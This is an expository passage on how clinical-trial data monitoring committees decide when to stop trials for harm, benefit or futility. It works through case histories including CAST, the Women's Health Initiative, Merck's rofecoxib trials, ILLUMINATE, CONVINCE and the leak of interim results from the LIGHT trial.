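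A claim of benefit needs stronger evidence than a claim of harm because it must convince regulators and persuade doctors to change what they prescribe. A trial that stops early also has less data on side effects, especially those that take years to appear. In MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure, the threshold for benefit was 3.5 at every interim look and 2.05 at the end. The threshold for harm ranged from −2.6 to −2.3, because doctors had feared that beta-blockers would harm these patients. The drug crossed the threshold for benefit halfway through the trial.

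The argument for stopping on weaker evidence of harm is less persuasive when doctors already use the treatment or other evidence favours it. In an earlier trial, vesnarinone had appeared to cut deaths by more than half, with 13 deaths on the drug and 33 on placebo. Patients and cardiologists were enthusiastic, and showing only that it did not prolong life would have left its place in treatment unsettled. The committee let the trial continue until the evidence of harm was clear, by which time 292 patients on the higher dose had died against 242 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size. Waiting gave doctors a convincing answer but kept patients in the trial on a harmful drug for longer.

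The main objection to stopping a trial on limited evidence of harm is that it could end the development of a useful drug. DeMets and colleagues point out that a drug rarely gets a second chance after its trial is stopped by mistake. In ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, early results showed more deaths on the drug, with a z-score of about −2. The committee let the trial continue, and the final results from its 16,000 patients showed that atenolol reduced deaths by 15%. A paused AI training run may be easier to resume than a stopped drug trial.

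ISIS-1 is a good argument against stopping at −2, but its early result would not have crossed the Pocock boundary of −2.41. In general, a drug that works is unlikely to cross a properly designed boundary for harm. If a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the effect its designers hope for, and the drug has that effect, the chance that the trial ever crosses the five-look Pocock boundary for harm is below 1 in 10,000. If the effect is half as large, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The drugs at greatest risk of being wrongly stopped are those that do nothing for the main endpoint but relieve symptoms, and those that do harm at first and good later, which these calculations do not cover.

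### Stopping because the trial cannot succeed

A committee can also recommend stopping for futility, meaning that the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far and an assumption about the rest:

conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c)/√(1 − t)]

Here *z* is the current z-score, *t* is the fraction of planned events that have occurred so far, *c* is the final threshold, and *θ* is the final z-score the designers would expect if the drug worked as they hoped. For a trial with a 90% chance of success, *θ* is about 3.24. Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% or 20%.

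In the five-look example, a z-score of −2.5 at the second look gives a conditional power of 1.5%. A 20% futility rule would have applied at about −0.9, well before the score reached the harm boundary. At the first look, however, the score would have to fall to about −2.9 before that rule applied, because most of the trial lies ahead and could reverse the trend. A separate harm boundary therefore matters most at the beginning, when futility rules are hard to trigger.

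Futility rules cannot increase false claims of benefit, but they can end a trial that would have succeeded. The loss is small if the data are sound. With a 20% rule, a trial that had a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect keeps at least an 87.5% chance, even if the committee checks continuously.

LUME-Lung 2, a trial of a lung cancer treatment, stopped after an interim analysis put its conditional power (the chance of a significant result if the trial continued) at about 10%. The final analysis then showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis had used the hospital investigators' judgements of whether each cancer had progressed, while the final one used central adjudication and included some further follow-up. The committee may have applied the right formula to the wrong data.

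### The antiarrhythmic drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a trial stopped early for harm. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the irregularities. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to test whether these two drugs and a third, moricizine, prevented sudden death.

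The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were so confident of benefit that they planned to test only for it, at a one-sided level of 5%. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring committee tightened this to 2.5% and added an equally strict boundary for harm. The committee called the harm boundary advisory because it did not want to be bound by it. Half of each 2.5% became available at a steady rate during the trial, and the rest only at the end. This made the boundary easier to cross early in the trial than O'Brien and Fleming's.

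To stay objective, the committee also chose to see the groups only as Drug X and Drug Y. By September 1988 there had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y, together about 5% of the expected events. The members decided not to stop the trial, regardless of which group was on placebo, and did not ask which it was. Y was the active treatment. SISCER calculates a z-score of −3.43, and the threshold would have been −3.22.

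The trial's coordinating centre saw the results worsen over the next few months and alerted the institute in January 1989. It showed the institute unblinded tables in February, and the committee learned the results, including which group was which, in a conference call on 2 March. In a company's trial, this sequence would have given the sponsor the interim results before the committee saw them.

By the April meeting, the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the harm boundary, with a z-score of −3.22 against a threshold of −2.97. There had been 33 sudden deaths on encainide and flecainide, compared with 9 on the matching placebos. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute quickly alerted regulators and the public. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the final figures for 1,498 patients, of whom 56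 died on the drugs and 25 on placebo. Accounts of CAST often report 63 deaths against 26, but those totals include patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo.

Conditional power would have been a poor warning sign here. SISCER puts the chance, as of the April meeting, of eventually proving a benefit at 33% if the drugs had reduced sudden deaths by 25% from then on and the trial had reached its originally planned number of events. With the lower number of events that investigators by then expected, the chance was about 10%.

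SISCER treats the partial blinding as a mistake, because members who don't know which group is which rely on what they already believe. Partial blinding also rules out an asymmetric boundary, since nobody can apply a different standard to harm without knowing which group is on the drug. But stopping in September might also have been a problem, because when staff later asked the hospitals for unreported events, the count for that date changed from 3 against 19 to 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary.

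The trial continued with moricizine alone, and this time the committee adopted an asymmetric rule, with 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit. The investigators also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks, and the committee recommended stopping the trial.

### The Women's Health Initiative

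The same institute sponsored a trial of oestrogen plus progestin, which many women took after menopause partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. It enrolled 16,608 mostly healthy women. Because the treatment might raise the risk of some diseases and lower the risk of others, the trial needed more than one stopping boundary.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the committee built its plan. Statisticians wrote scenarios of how the results might look with about two-thirds of the data in, and the members each said whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. They relied mostly on the results for heart disease and breast cancer, because preventing heart disease was the main hoped-for benefit and breast cancer was the main feared harm.

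Because the participants were healthy volunteers, the final plan used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries that allowed a 5% overall chance of a false positive for harm but only 2.5% for benefit. The statisticians also defined a global index, the time until a woman first had any of eight events, including heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, hip fracture and death from other causes. If one disease crossed its harm boundary, the committee would consider stopping only if the index's z-score was also below −1.0.

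The plan was less protective than it would seem from the 5% threshold alone. It applied the full 5% to breast cancer but divided another 5% among seven other outcomes, including heart disease and stroke, which left about 0.7% for each. For heart disease, the plan therefore required stronger evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The statisticians had also expected hormones to act slowly, so they gave little weight in their z-scores to events soon after a woman joined. After another trial reported extra heart disease in the first year of the same treatment in 1998, the committee also asked for unweighted scores.

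By early 2000 the unweighted scores for heart disease and stroke had passed −1.96 but not their boundaries. The committee had participants informed of the risks that year and again in 2001, but let the trial continue. In 2002 the breast cancer score reached −3.19, past its boundary of −2.32, and the global index stood at −1.62. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years early.

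The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported these results:

| Event | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) |
| Heart disease | 164 | 122 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |
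| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) |
| Any event in the global index | 751 | 623 | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) |
| Death from any cause | 231 | 218 | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) |

The breast cancer result crossed the boundary because of the weighting. The published interval implies an unweighted z-score of about −1.95, which would not have crossed it. The results as a whole make a stronger case for stopping than breast cancer alone, and the committee also cited heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the lungs.

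### Why boundaries do not decide

In *Enhancing Trial Integrity by Protecting the Independence of Data Monitoring Committees* (2014), Fleming, Hennekens and colleagues list the phrase "stopping rules" among common myths about committees and prefer "monitoring guidelines". A stopping boundary usually covers one endpoint in one trial, while a committee also has to consider side effects, missing data and information from outside the trial.

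CARET tested beta-carotene and vitamin A in smokers and asbestos workers. Lung cancer was 28% more common among those taking the supplements, an increase that did not meet the trial's own criteria for stopping. The committee still recommended ending treatment 21 months early, because a Finnish trial of beta-carotene had just found a similar increase.

Judgement can also delay a stop. Milrinone, a heart-failure drug, improved heart function and the ability to exercise, and some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death for those benefits. The committee monitoring its trial let the trial continue after a survival benefit had become unlikely. It recommended stopping only when deaths crossed the harm boundary, at 168 of 561 patients on the drug and 127 of 527 on placebo.

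A committee sympathetic to the company that chose it could use this discretion to keep waiting for more data. A boundary written in advance doesn't prevent that, but outsiders can ask for an explanation if the trial continues after crossing it. Members can also cite the boundary to a reluctant sponsor, as in the later trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

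A trial is most likely to cross a stopping boundary for benefit when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol of a large review, calls this stopping at a "random high" and predicts that later trials of the same treatment will find smaller effects.

Small trials that stop early for benefit are especially prone to overstating it. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises an earlier review, by Montori and colleagues, of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. The trials had a median of 66 events and a median risk reduction of 47%. With 66 events, a trial needs an observed reduction of roughly 38% to reach a z-score of 1.96 and 52% to reach 3, so a trial that stops at that point will show a large effect whatever the true effect is.

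The larger review, published by Bassler and colleagues in 2010, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the others found a 20% reduction in risk, for example, the stopped trials would typically have found a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

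Statisticians objected that this comparison overstates the problem, because removing the trials that stopped at a random high leaves a group with too many random lows. Suppose many identical trials test a drug whose true hazard ratio is 0.75. Each plans for about 500 events, has a 90% chance of detecting the effect, and uses an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with one look halfway. About 31% of the trials will stop at that look, with an average hazard ratio of 0.65. The rest will finish with an average of 0.77. Dividing the first average by the second gives 0.84, even though the boundary has worked as intended. The average logarithm of the hazard ratio across all the trials, weighted by their numbers of events, is exactly right.

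The objection is correct about the whole body of evidence, but a doctor often has only the trial that stopped. In this example, that trial's estimate would be too optimistic on average, even though the drug works. Bassler's ratio doesn't reliably show how much to correct the estimate, because part of the gap comes from sorting the trials by their results.

Readers can judge the risk better if they know how the trial stopped. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current guidance on reporting trials, warns that unplanned looks at the data after very few events, without statistical guidelines, are likely to come when the results are at an extreme. It asks authors to report why a trial stopped, who decided to stop it and what part the funder played. Stopping early for harm can exaggerate the harm in the same way, and a boundary that is easier to cross at the start allows a trial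 to stop after fewer events. Exaggerating the harm matters little if a drug has no benefit, but it matters more for a drug like milrinone, where patients might weigh the risk against feeling better.

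## Case histories of monitoring committees in company-sponsored trials

CAST and the Women's Health Initiative were sponsored by a government institute with no product to sell. In a company's trial, the committee may have to make a recommendation that costs the sponsor billions of dollars. The best-documented examples date from around 2000, and several concern Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx).

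Merck began selling rofecoxib in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped rofecoxib would cause fewer of these problems.

### VIGOR: rofecoxib against naproxen

VIGOR enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For a median of nine months, half took naproxen and half took rofecoxib at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Fifty-six patients on rofecoxib had an ulcer, bleed or similar gastrointestinal event, compared with 121 on naproxen.

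Rofecoxib did worse than naproxen on thrombotic events, those caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks and most strokes. Yates (2002), a Merck vice president writing to doctors about changes to the drug's label, gives the number of events that blinded adjudicators confirmed. There were 17 on rofecoxib and 9 on naproxen in the first four months of treatment, 29 and 15 by eight months, and 45 and 19 by the end.

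The final count gives a z-score of about 3.2, well above the Pocock boundary of 2.41 for five looks. The eight-month count gives about 2.1, which is below it. These counts go by each patient's time on treatment, not by calendar date, so they don't show exactly what the monitoring committee saw when it last met, in December 1999, while the trial was still running. Its tables may also have included events not yet adjudicated. But the evidence it had was probably weaker than the final figures suggest.

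Most public information about the committee comes from a National Public Radio (NPR) investigation, quoted at length in the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006). The committee had five members. When the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt became its chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. A second member gave paid talks for Merck's speakers bureau in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten when NPR first asked him. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A Merck lawyer said that the employee's presence did not stifle discussion.

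In December the committee decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, but when Weinblatt insisted, it offered to analyse the events reported by a cut-off date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. Soon afterwards, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Weinblatt replied to NPR that he had always exercised independent judgement, and that the committee "had completed its task" before his service on the advisory board.

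Because of the cut-off date, Merck's article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib, which lowered the reported rate from 0.49% to 0.42%. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the article also gave the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. It therefore reported a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of stating that heart attacks were almost five times as common on rofecoxib. The drug's label did not describe the heart results until April 2002.

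Several experts told NPR that, in hindsight, the committee should have stopped the VIGOR trial. The committee said in its defence that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the question. Curt Furberg, one of the critics, answered that there was no good evidence that naproxen protects the heart.

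The committee's uncertainty mattered more to doctors deciding what to prescribe than to the people in the trial. A patient who had a heart attack on rofecoxib and would not have had one on naproxen was worse off either way. A better defence of the committee is that rofecoxib also reduced stomach bleeds. By the end of the trial, it had prevented about 21 of the most serious stomach events and was associated with 26 additional thrombotic events. Reasonable people could have disagreed about that balance in December, when both numbers were smaller.

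VIGOR does not prove that money swayed the committee, because members with no ties to Merck might have made the same decision from the same tables, and the chair did press the company for an analysis that Merck wanted to delay. The case against letting the company attend closed sessions is stronger. Merck proposed the cut-off date after one of its employees had heard the private deliberations, so it could not show that it had chosen the date without knowing the results. The sponsor of HA-1A had the same problem when it changed its endpoint.

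The contract shows another gap in the FDA's ban on ongoing relationships, which does not clearly cover work that a committee member accepts after the last meeting. The prospect of such work could influence a member during the trial. A sponsor could close the gap by agreeing not to hire members for a year or two after the trial.

### The Alzheimer's trials: no committee

Merck also tested rofecoxib against placebo in elderly people, hoping to slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. One year-long trial, protocol 091, followed 692 patients with the disease. Another, protocol 078, enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment. Merck extended it from two years to four because fewer participants than expected were developing Alzheimer's.

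Neither the investigators at the hospitals nor the ethics committees could compare deaths between the groups, but a statistician at Merck could. In April 2001, with protocol 091 finished and 078 still running, the statistician wrote an internal memorandum on the deaths in both. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, compare this memorandum with what Merck told the FDA three months later:

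| Analysis of the two trials | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memorandum, April 2001 | 34 | 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | 57 | 29 |

The first two rows each add up to 46 deaths, but the two sets of deaths are not identical. The memorandum used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps counting patients after they stop taking their pills. For protocol 078, the report to the FDA counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of its end. That method can miss harm if a drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it and they die more than 14 days later. For protocol 091, the report included deaths in the three months after the trial, which added more deaths on placebo than on rofecoxib.

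The memorandum's combined hazard ratio was 2.99, with a confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. That implies a z-score of about 3.3, while the counts in the report to the FDA give about 1.8. A committee using a Pocock boundary of 2.41 for deaths would have had grounds to stop based on the memorandum's analysis but not on the counts reported to the FDA. Protocol 078's results alone gave a z-score of about 2.35, just below the boundary, so the committee would also have had to consider the finished trial, as CARET's monitoring committee did with the Finnish results.

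In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics committees knew about the excess deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078. Merck replied that there was no such board. It had not informed the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and it described the excess deaths as "small numeric differences" that were probably due to chance. Yet for an internal meeting that November, the company had circulated slides covering three Alzheimer's trials, in which the risk of death on rofecoxib was 2.56 times that on placebo (p = 0.001).

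Protocol 078 continued for about two more years after the memorandum. During that time, another 20 people on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died, a difference that, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The drug did not protect against Alzheimer's, and participants taking it were 46% more likely to be diagnosed with the disease. In 2003, Merck sent the FDA its intention-to-treat figures on deaths.

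Psaty and Kronmal argue that a monitoring committee would have stopped the trial early because of the deaths and the Alzheimer's diagnoses. They were not neutral, because Kronmal had obtained the documents while working for a lawyer who was suing Merck. Merck's own account is no more neutral. In September 2006 it released a report that its board had commissioned from a law firm, which found that senior management had acted with integrity throughout the drug's development. A securities lawyer with no part in the litigation said in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* that such firms are "not paid to be impartial".

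The counts of thrombotic events are a better reason to doubt that a committee would have stopped protocol 078. Yates's letter gives these counts for two placebo-controlled trials of elderly patients, which must be the same two Alzheimer's trials because the group sizes match those in Merck's report to the FDA. There were fewer events on rofecoxib than on placebo, 21 against 35. Committee members who saw more deaths but fewer heart attacks and strokes might have suspected chance and asked for another few months of data.

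Even so, this case is stronger evidence for monitoring committees than VIGOR is against them. No one can know what a committee would have recommended, but its members would have seen the deaths by treatment group, and their jobs would not have depended on Merck. The FDA assumed that a committee existed and was relying on it to warn of safety problems. Without one, the only people who could compare the groups worked for the company selling the drug.

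### APPROVe: rofecoxib against placebo

Merck's next large trial, APPROVe, tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent new polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It enrolled 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed, and this time the trial had both a monitoring committee and a placebo group.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had confirmed thrombotic events in the first 18 months, compared with 24 and 6 in the second 18 months. The trial's monitoring committee had no formal stopping rule.

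The committee would not have met a strict test of independence. A Merck statistician who owned shares in the company sat on it without a vote. One voting member, Marvin Konstam, had received consulting fees from Merck and became an author of the trial's main publication. The EMA would now count that authorship as a conflict if he had planned it in advance. He was also first author on a 2001 analysis that pooled 23 trials and found no significant excess of cardiovascular events on rofecoxib compared with placebo. Another voting member, D. Bjorkman, was apparently the same David Bjorkman who had served on VIGOR's committee and given the talks for Merck.

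The committee nevertheless told Merck on 23 September 2004 that the drug appeared to be harming patients' hearts, according to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. It recommended stopping the trial about two months early. By then, 45 patients on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo had had events, and the final counts were 46 and 26. A Merck executive quoted in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004) said that the committee had recommended only halting the trial, and that the company itself decided to withdraw the drug. Merck did so on 30 September, giving up sales of about $2.5 billion a year.

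APPROVe makes it harder to blame VIGOR's outcome on financial ties alone, because its committee had similar ties, and probably a member in common with VIGOR's, but recommended stopping the trial. The main difference may have been the evidence. APPROVe's control group took a placebo, so a difference in heart attacks could not be explained by the control treatment preventing them, and the committee members had known since 2000 to watch for heart problems.

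The case still doesn't show that such ties are harmless, because a more independent committee might have acted sooner. High blood pressure and fluid retention were more common on rofecoxib early in the trial. Rates of heart failure and related conditions began to differ between the groups at about five months, and these conditions eventually affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and 4 in the control group. Judging whether the committee was slow would require the tables from its earlier meetings. By the time it acted, 1,857 participants had completed three years of treatment, so the recommendation helped people taking the drug on prescription much more than those in the trial.

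### ILLUMINATE: torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, and the company hoped this would prevent heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients received either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. The planned follow-up averaged four and a half years.

The monitoring committee for Pfizer's torcetrapib trial received a safety report every month and a fuller analysis every quarter. Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster* names Charles Hennekens as its chair. Although Hennekens later criticized the phrase "stopping rules", the committee had a preset boundary for deaths. At the start of November 2006, it told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop. On 1 December, there were 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group, a difference with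 a z-score of about 2.7. The committee recommended ending the trial because the difference had crossed the boundary.

*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at seven the next morning. Senior executives were discussing it by eight, and less than three hours later they had decided to stop. By evening the company had abandoned the drug, on which it had spent nearly $1 billion.

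The counts of 82 and 51 deaths are interim figures, though some later accounts give them as final. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives final death rates of 1.2% on torcetrapib and 0.8% on atorvastatin alone. It lists 49 cardiovascular and 40 other deaths on torcetrapib, and 35 and 20 on atorvastatin alone. These add up to 89 and 55, but 55 deaths among 7,534 patients would be 0.7%, so the breakdown probably omits a few deaths that nobody could classify. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) gives a final hazard ratio for death of 1.58 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The interim counts imply almost the same ratio, 1.61, so the excess deaths that the committee acted on were not a short-lived chance fluctuation.

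Among these cases, ILLUMINATE is the best evidence that a committee can keep a company from learning its own results. On the Thursday before the committee made its recommendation, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. If he had known about the deaths, saying that would have been reckless and possibly illegal.

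The torcetrapib case is weaker evidence that sponsors accept bad news in general. Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib two years earlier and was facing thousands of former users in court, so Pfizer's executives knew how expensive it could be to ignore a warning about heart attacks. Torcetrapib was not yet on sale, so stopping at once would spare Pfizer most of that litigation. Sponsors would face a harder test if the recommendation rested on an ambiguous side effect and the precedent they remembered had been less expensive.

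### CONVINCE: a trial that ended for business reasons

A monitoring committee can advise a company to stop a trial but cannot make it continue one. CONVINCE compared a long-acting form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older treatments. Black and colleagues (2003) report in *Principal results of the controlled onset verapamil investigation* that the trial enrolled 16,602 patients at 661 centres in 15 countries, and that the sponsor closed it after an average of three years' follow-up instead of the planned five.

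The results played no part in the closure, because neither the company nor the investigators had seen them. The sponsor, G.D. Searle, had become part of the drug company Pharmacia in April 2000. Henry Black, who led the study, told the Associated Press in 2003 that the company gave "commercial reasons" without elaborating. The company had already spent around $50 million on the study.

CONVINCE was designed to show that verapamil was as good as the older drugs, which requires a narrow confidence interval and therefore many events. Wellbery's *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease* reports that the trial observed fewer than a third of the planned number, which makes the interval at least 1.7 times as wide as planned. HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short* reports 18% fewer heart attacks and 15% more strokes on verapamil, but it is impossible to tell how much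 of either difference was due to chance.

Because the company was blinded, it could not have stopped the trial to hide a bad result, and the closure did not bias the comparison. But thousands of people had accepted the risks and inconvenience of an experiment that could no longer answer its question. *JAMA*'s editors published the incomplete study to draw attention to this, with an editorial arguing that researchers have a duty that "transcends quarterly business plans". A committee can only object when a sponsor stops a trial without a scientific or safety reason. Protecting patients would require a contract, signed before enrolment, that obliged the sponsor or any company that bought it to fund the trial to the end.

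### Why these cases cannot show how often committees fail

Much of what the public knows about rofecoxib comes from lawsuits. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, they released about 20 million pages of the company's documents. Without the lawsuits, Psaty and Kronmal would not have had the April 2001 memorandum. Leaks and public quarrels revealed other disputes, including those over the LIGHT trial of an obesity drug and AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Lawyers and reporters take no interest in a committee that reads its tables carefully and correctly recommends continuing a trial.

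Public case histories can make committees seem to fail more often than they do if failures are more likely than successes to be publicized. Suppose committees oversee 1,000 company trials and do badly in 20 of them. If half of the failures and 1% of the successes become public, outsiders will know of ten failures and about ten successes. They might conclude that committees fail half the time, when the true rate is 2%.

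Some failures are also less likely to become public than others. Patients may eventually sue if a committee is slow to recognise harm and the drug goes on sale, but probably nobody will find out if a committee wrongly stops the trial of a useful drug, because the trial ended before it could show the benefit. The public cases may therefore overstate how often committees fail, while making it look as if they nearly always err by waiting too long.

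The cases are also old. All of these trials except ILLUMINATE ended before the FDA issued its full guidance in 2006, and a company that put an employee in the closed sessions today would be going against written advice. The guidance may have made such arrangements rarer, but more case histories would not show whether it has. Regulators could find out by having auditors read the closed-session minutes and tables from a random sample of finished company trials, including trials whose committees nobody has complained about.

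## What monitoring committees keep secret and what they publish

Auditors would have to ask for closed-session minutes and tables because almost nobody outside the committee sees them during a trial, and few people see them afterwards. The case for secrecy is strong for some of a committee's material and weak for the rest:

| | Who sees it during the trial | Who sees it afterwards | Main reason for secrecy |
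|---|---|---|---|
| Interim results by treatment group | The committee and the reporting statisticians | The sponsor and regulators, seldom the public | Early results mislead people and change their behaviour |
| Deliberations | People in the closed session | Regulators, if the sponsor sends them the minutes | Accounts of the discussion would reveal the results, and members might speak less freely |
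| Recommendations | The sponsor and steering committee, sometimes ethics committees and regulators | Often the public, if the trial stopped early | The reasons for a change can reveal the results |
| Charter | Members, the sponsor and, on request, regulators | Rarely the public | Stopping rules help outsiders guess the results |

The ICH's guideline on study reports, E3, asks companies to send regulators the committee's minutes and the data it reviewed, but it doesn't ask companies to publish either.

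A less obvious worry is that publishing a committee's charter can reveal interim results. Suppose investors know from the charter that the committee will stop a trial at the halfway point if conditional power is below 20%. A recommendation to continue is meant to reveal nothing about the results, but these investors can work out from it that the drug's z-score is probably above −0.4, so the drug isn't doing much worse than placebo.

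### Why interim results stay secret

*Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) argues that early results are unreliable and that people act on them anyway. Its best example of unreliability is VALUE, a trial of two blood pressure drugs in about 15,000 patients. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan and 141 on amlodipine had died, a difference with a z-score of about 2. By the end of the trial, 841 patients on valsartan and 818 on amlodipine had died. Doctors who had seen the early figures might have taken their patients off valsartan.

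Such disclosures have kept some trials from giving reliable answers. In a Toronto trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer, the investigators routinely saw the interim results, which suggested no benefit. They lost interest, and the trial ended after only 125 patients. Another group had to run a second trial to get a reliable answer. In a trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib, the release of early results on tumour growth led patients in the control group to switch to the drug, so the trial could no longer show whether sorafenib helped people live longer.

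Advocates of secrecy chose these examples, and other trials would give a different impression. In Pfizer's torcetrapib trial, for instance, the interim deaths accurately predicted the final result. Trials can also continue after unwelcome publicity. Halfway through a North American trial of betaseron for multiple sclerosis, investigators in a similar European trial reported that the drug slowed the disease. The North American trial's monitoring committee wrote to its investigators that the trial was still worth finishing, but released no results. Patients stayed in the trial, which found no benefit when it was completed.

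Investigators sometimes publish interim results deliberately. Those running RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, did so in 2007. Richard Lilford and colleagues have argued that all interim data should be public, because keeping patients ignorant treats them merely as a means to an end. Fleming and colleagues reply that withholding unreliable data does not keep anyone ignorant, and that many patients join trials to help produce a reliable answer.

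The first half of that reply is too hasty, because a z-score of −2 for deaths is weak evidence, but still evidence that a patient might reasonably want to know about. The second half is stronger. If patients understand before they enrol that nobody will tell them the early results, and that a committee will review those results on their behalf, they have agreed to the secrecy. Their agreement is meaningful only if the committee is competent and independent, so keeping the results secret makes it more important to be open about the committee.

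### How a leak ended the LIGHT trial

Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, helps some people lose weight. The FDA was worried about the drug's effects on blood pressure and heart rate, so it required the developer, Orexigen, to run a large trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The trial, LIGHT, had about 9,000 patients. Thomas Fleming, the first author of the paper on confidentiality, chaired its monitoring committee.

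Waiting for the full results would have kept the drug off the market for years, so the FDA split the test into two stages. Orexigen could apply for approval once a quarter of the planned events had occurred, if the results ruled out a doubling of risk. The trial would then continue in order to rule out a 40% increase. According to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* (2015), a handful of people at Orexigen and its partner Takeda were to see the interim results, use them in the application and have nothing more to do with the trial.

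By the 25% analysis, 35 patients on Contrave and 59 on placebo had had an event, and the hazard ratio was 0.59. This was good evidence against a doubling of risk but poor evidence that the drug protected the heart. The z-score was about 2.5, while an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary would have required about 4.3 so early in the trial.

Orexigen shared the figures with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, including its chief executive. When the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, it knew about the sharing and had already decided that LIGHT could not settle whether the drug was safe. It required a second trial but made no public comment. In March 2015, Orexigen disclosed the results in a patent and a securities filing, which claimed a benefit for the heart. Its share price jumped by 50%, and sales of Contrave rose.

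Darren McGuire, a member of the monitoring committee, explained to AJMC how publicity about early results biases a trial. Patients may leave if good results make them fear they are on placebo, or if bad results make them fear they are on the drug. Either way, the two groups become more alike, so the trial is more likely to find no difference between them.

In LIGHT, patients who suspected they were on placebo could also ask their own doctor for Contrave. Suppose the drug really raised the risk of an event by 50%, and a third of the placebo group started taking it. The placebo group's rate would rise by about 17%, and the trial would show an increase in risk of about 29% instead of 50%. In most trials a bias towards no difference hurts the sponsor. But LIGHT was meant to show that the drug did not raise the risk by 40%, so the leak could have made a harmful drug look acceptable.

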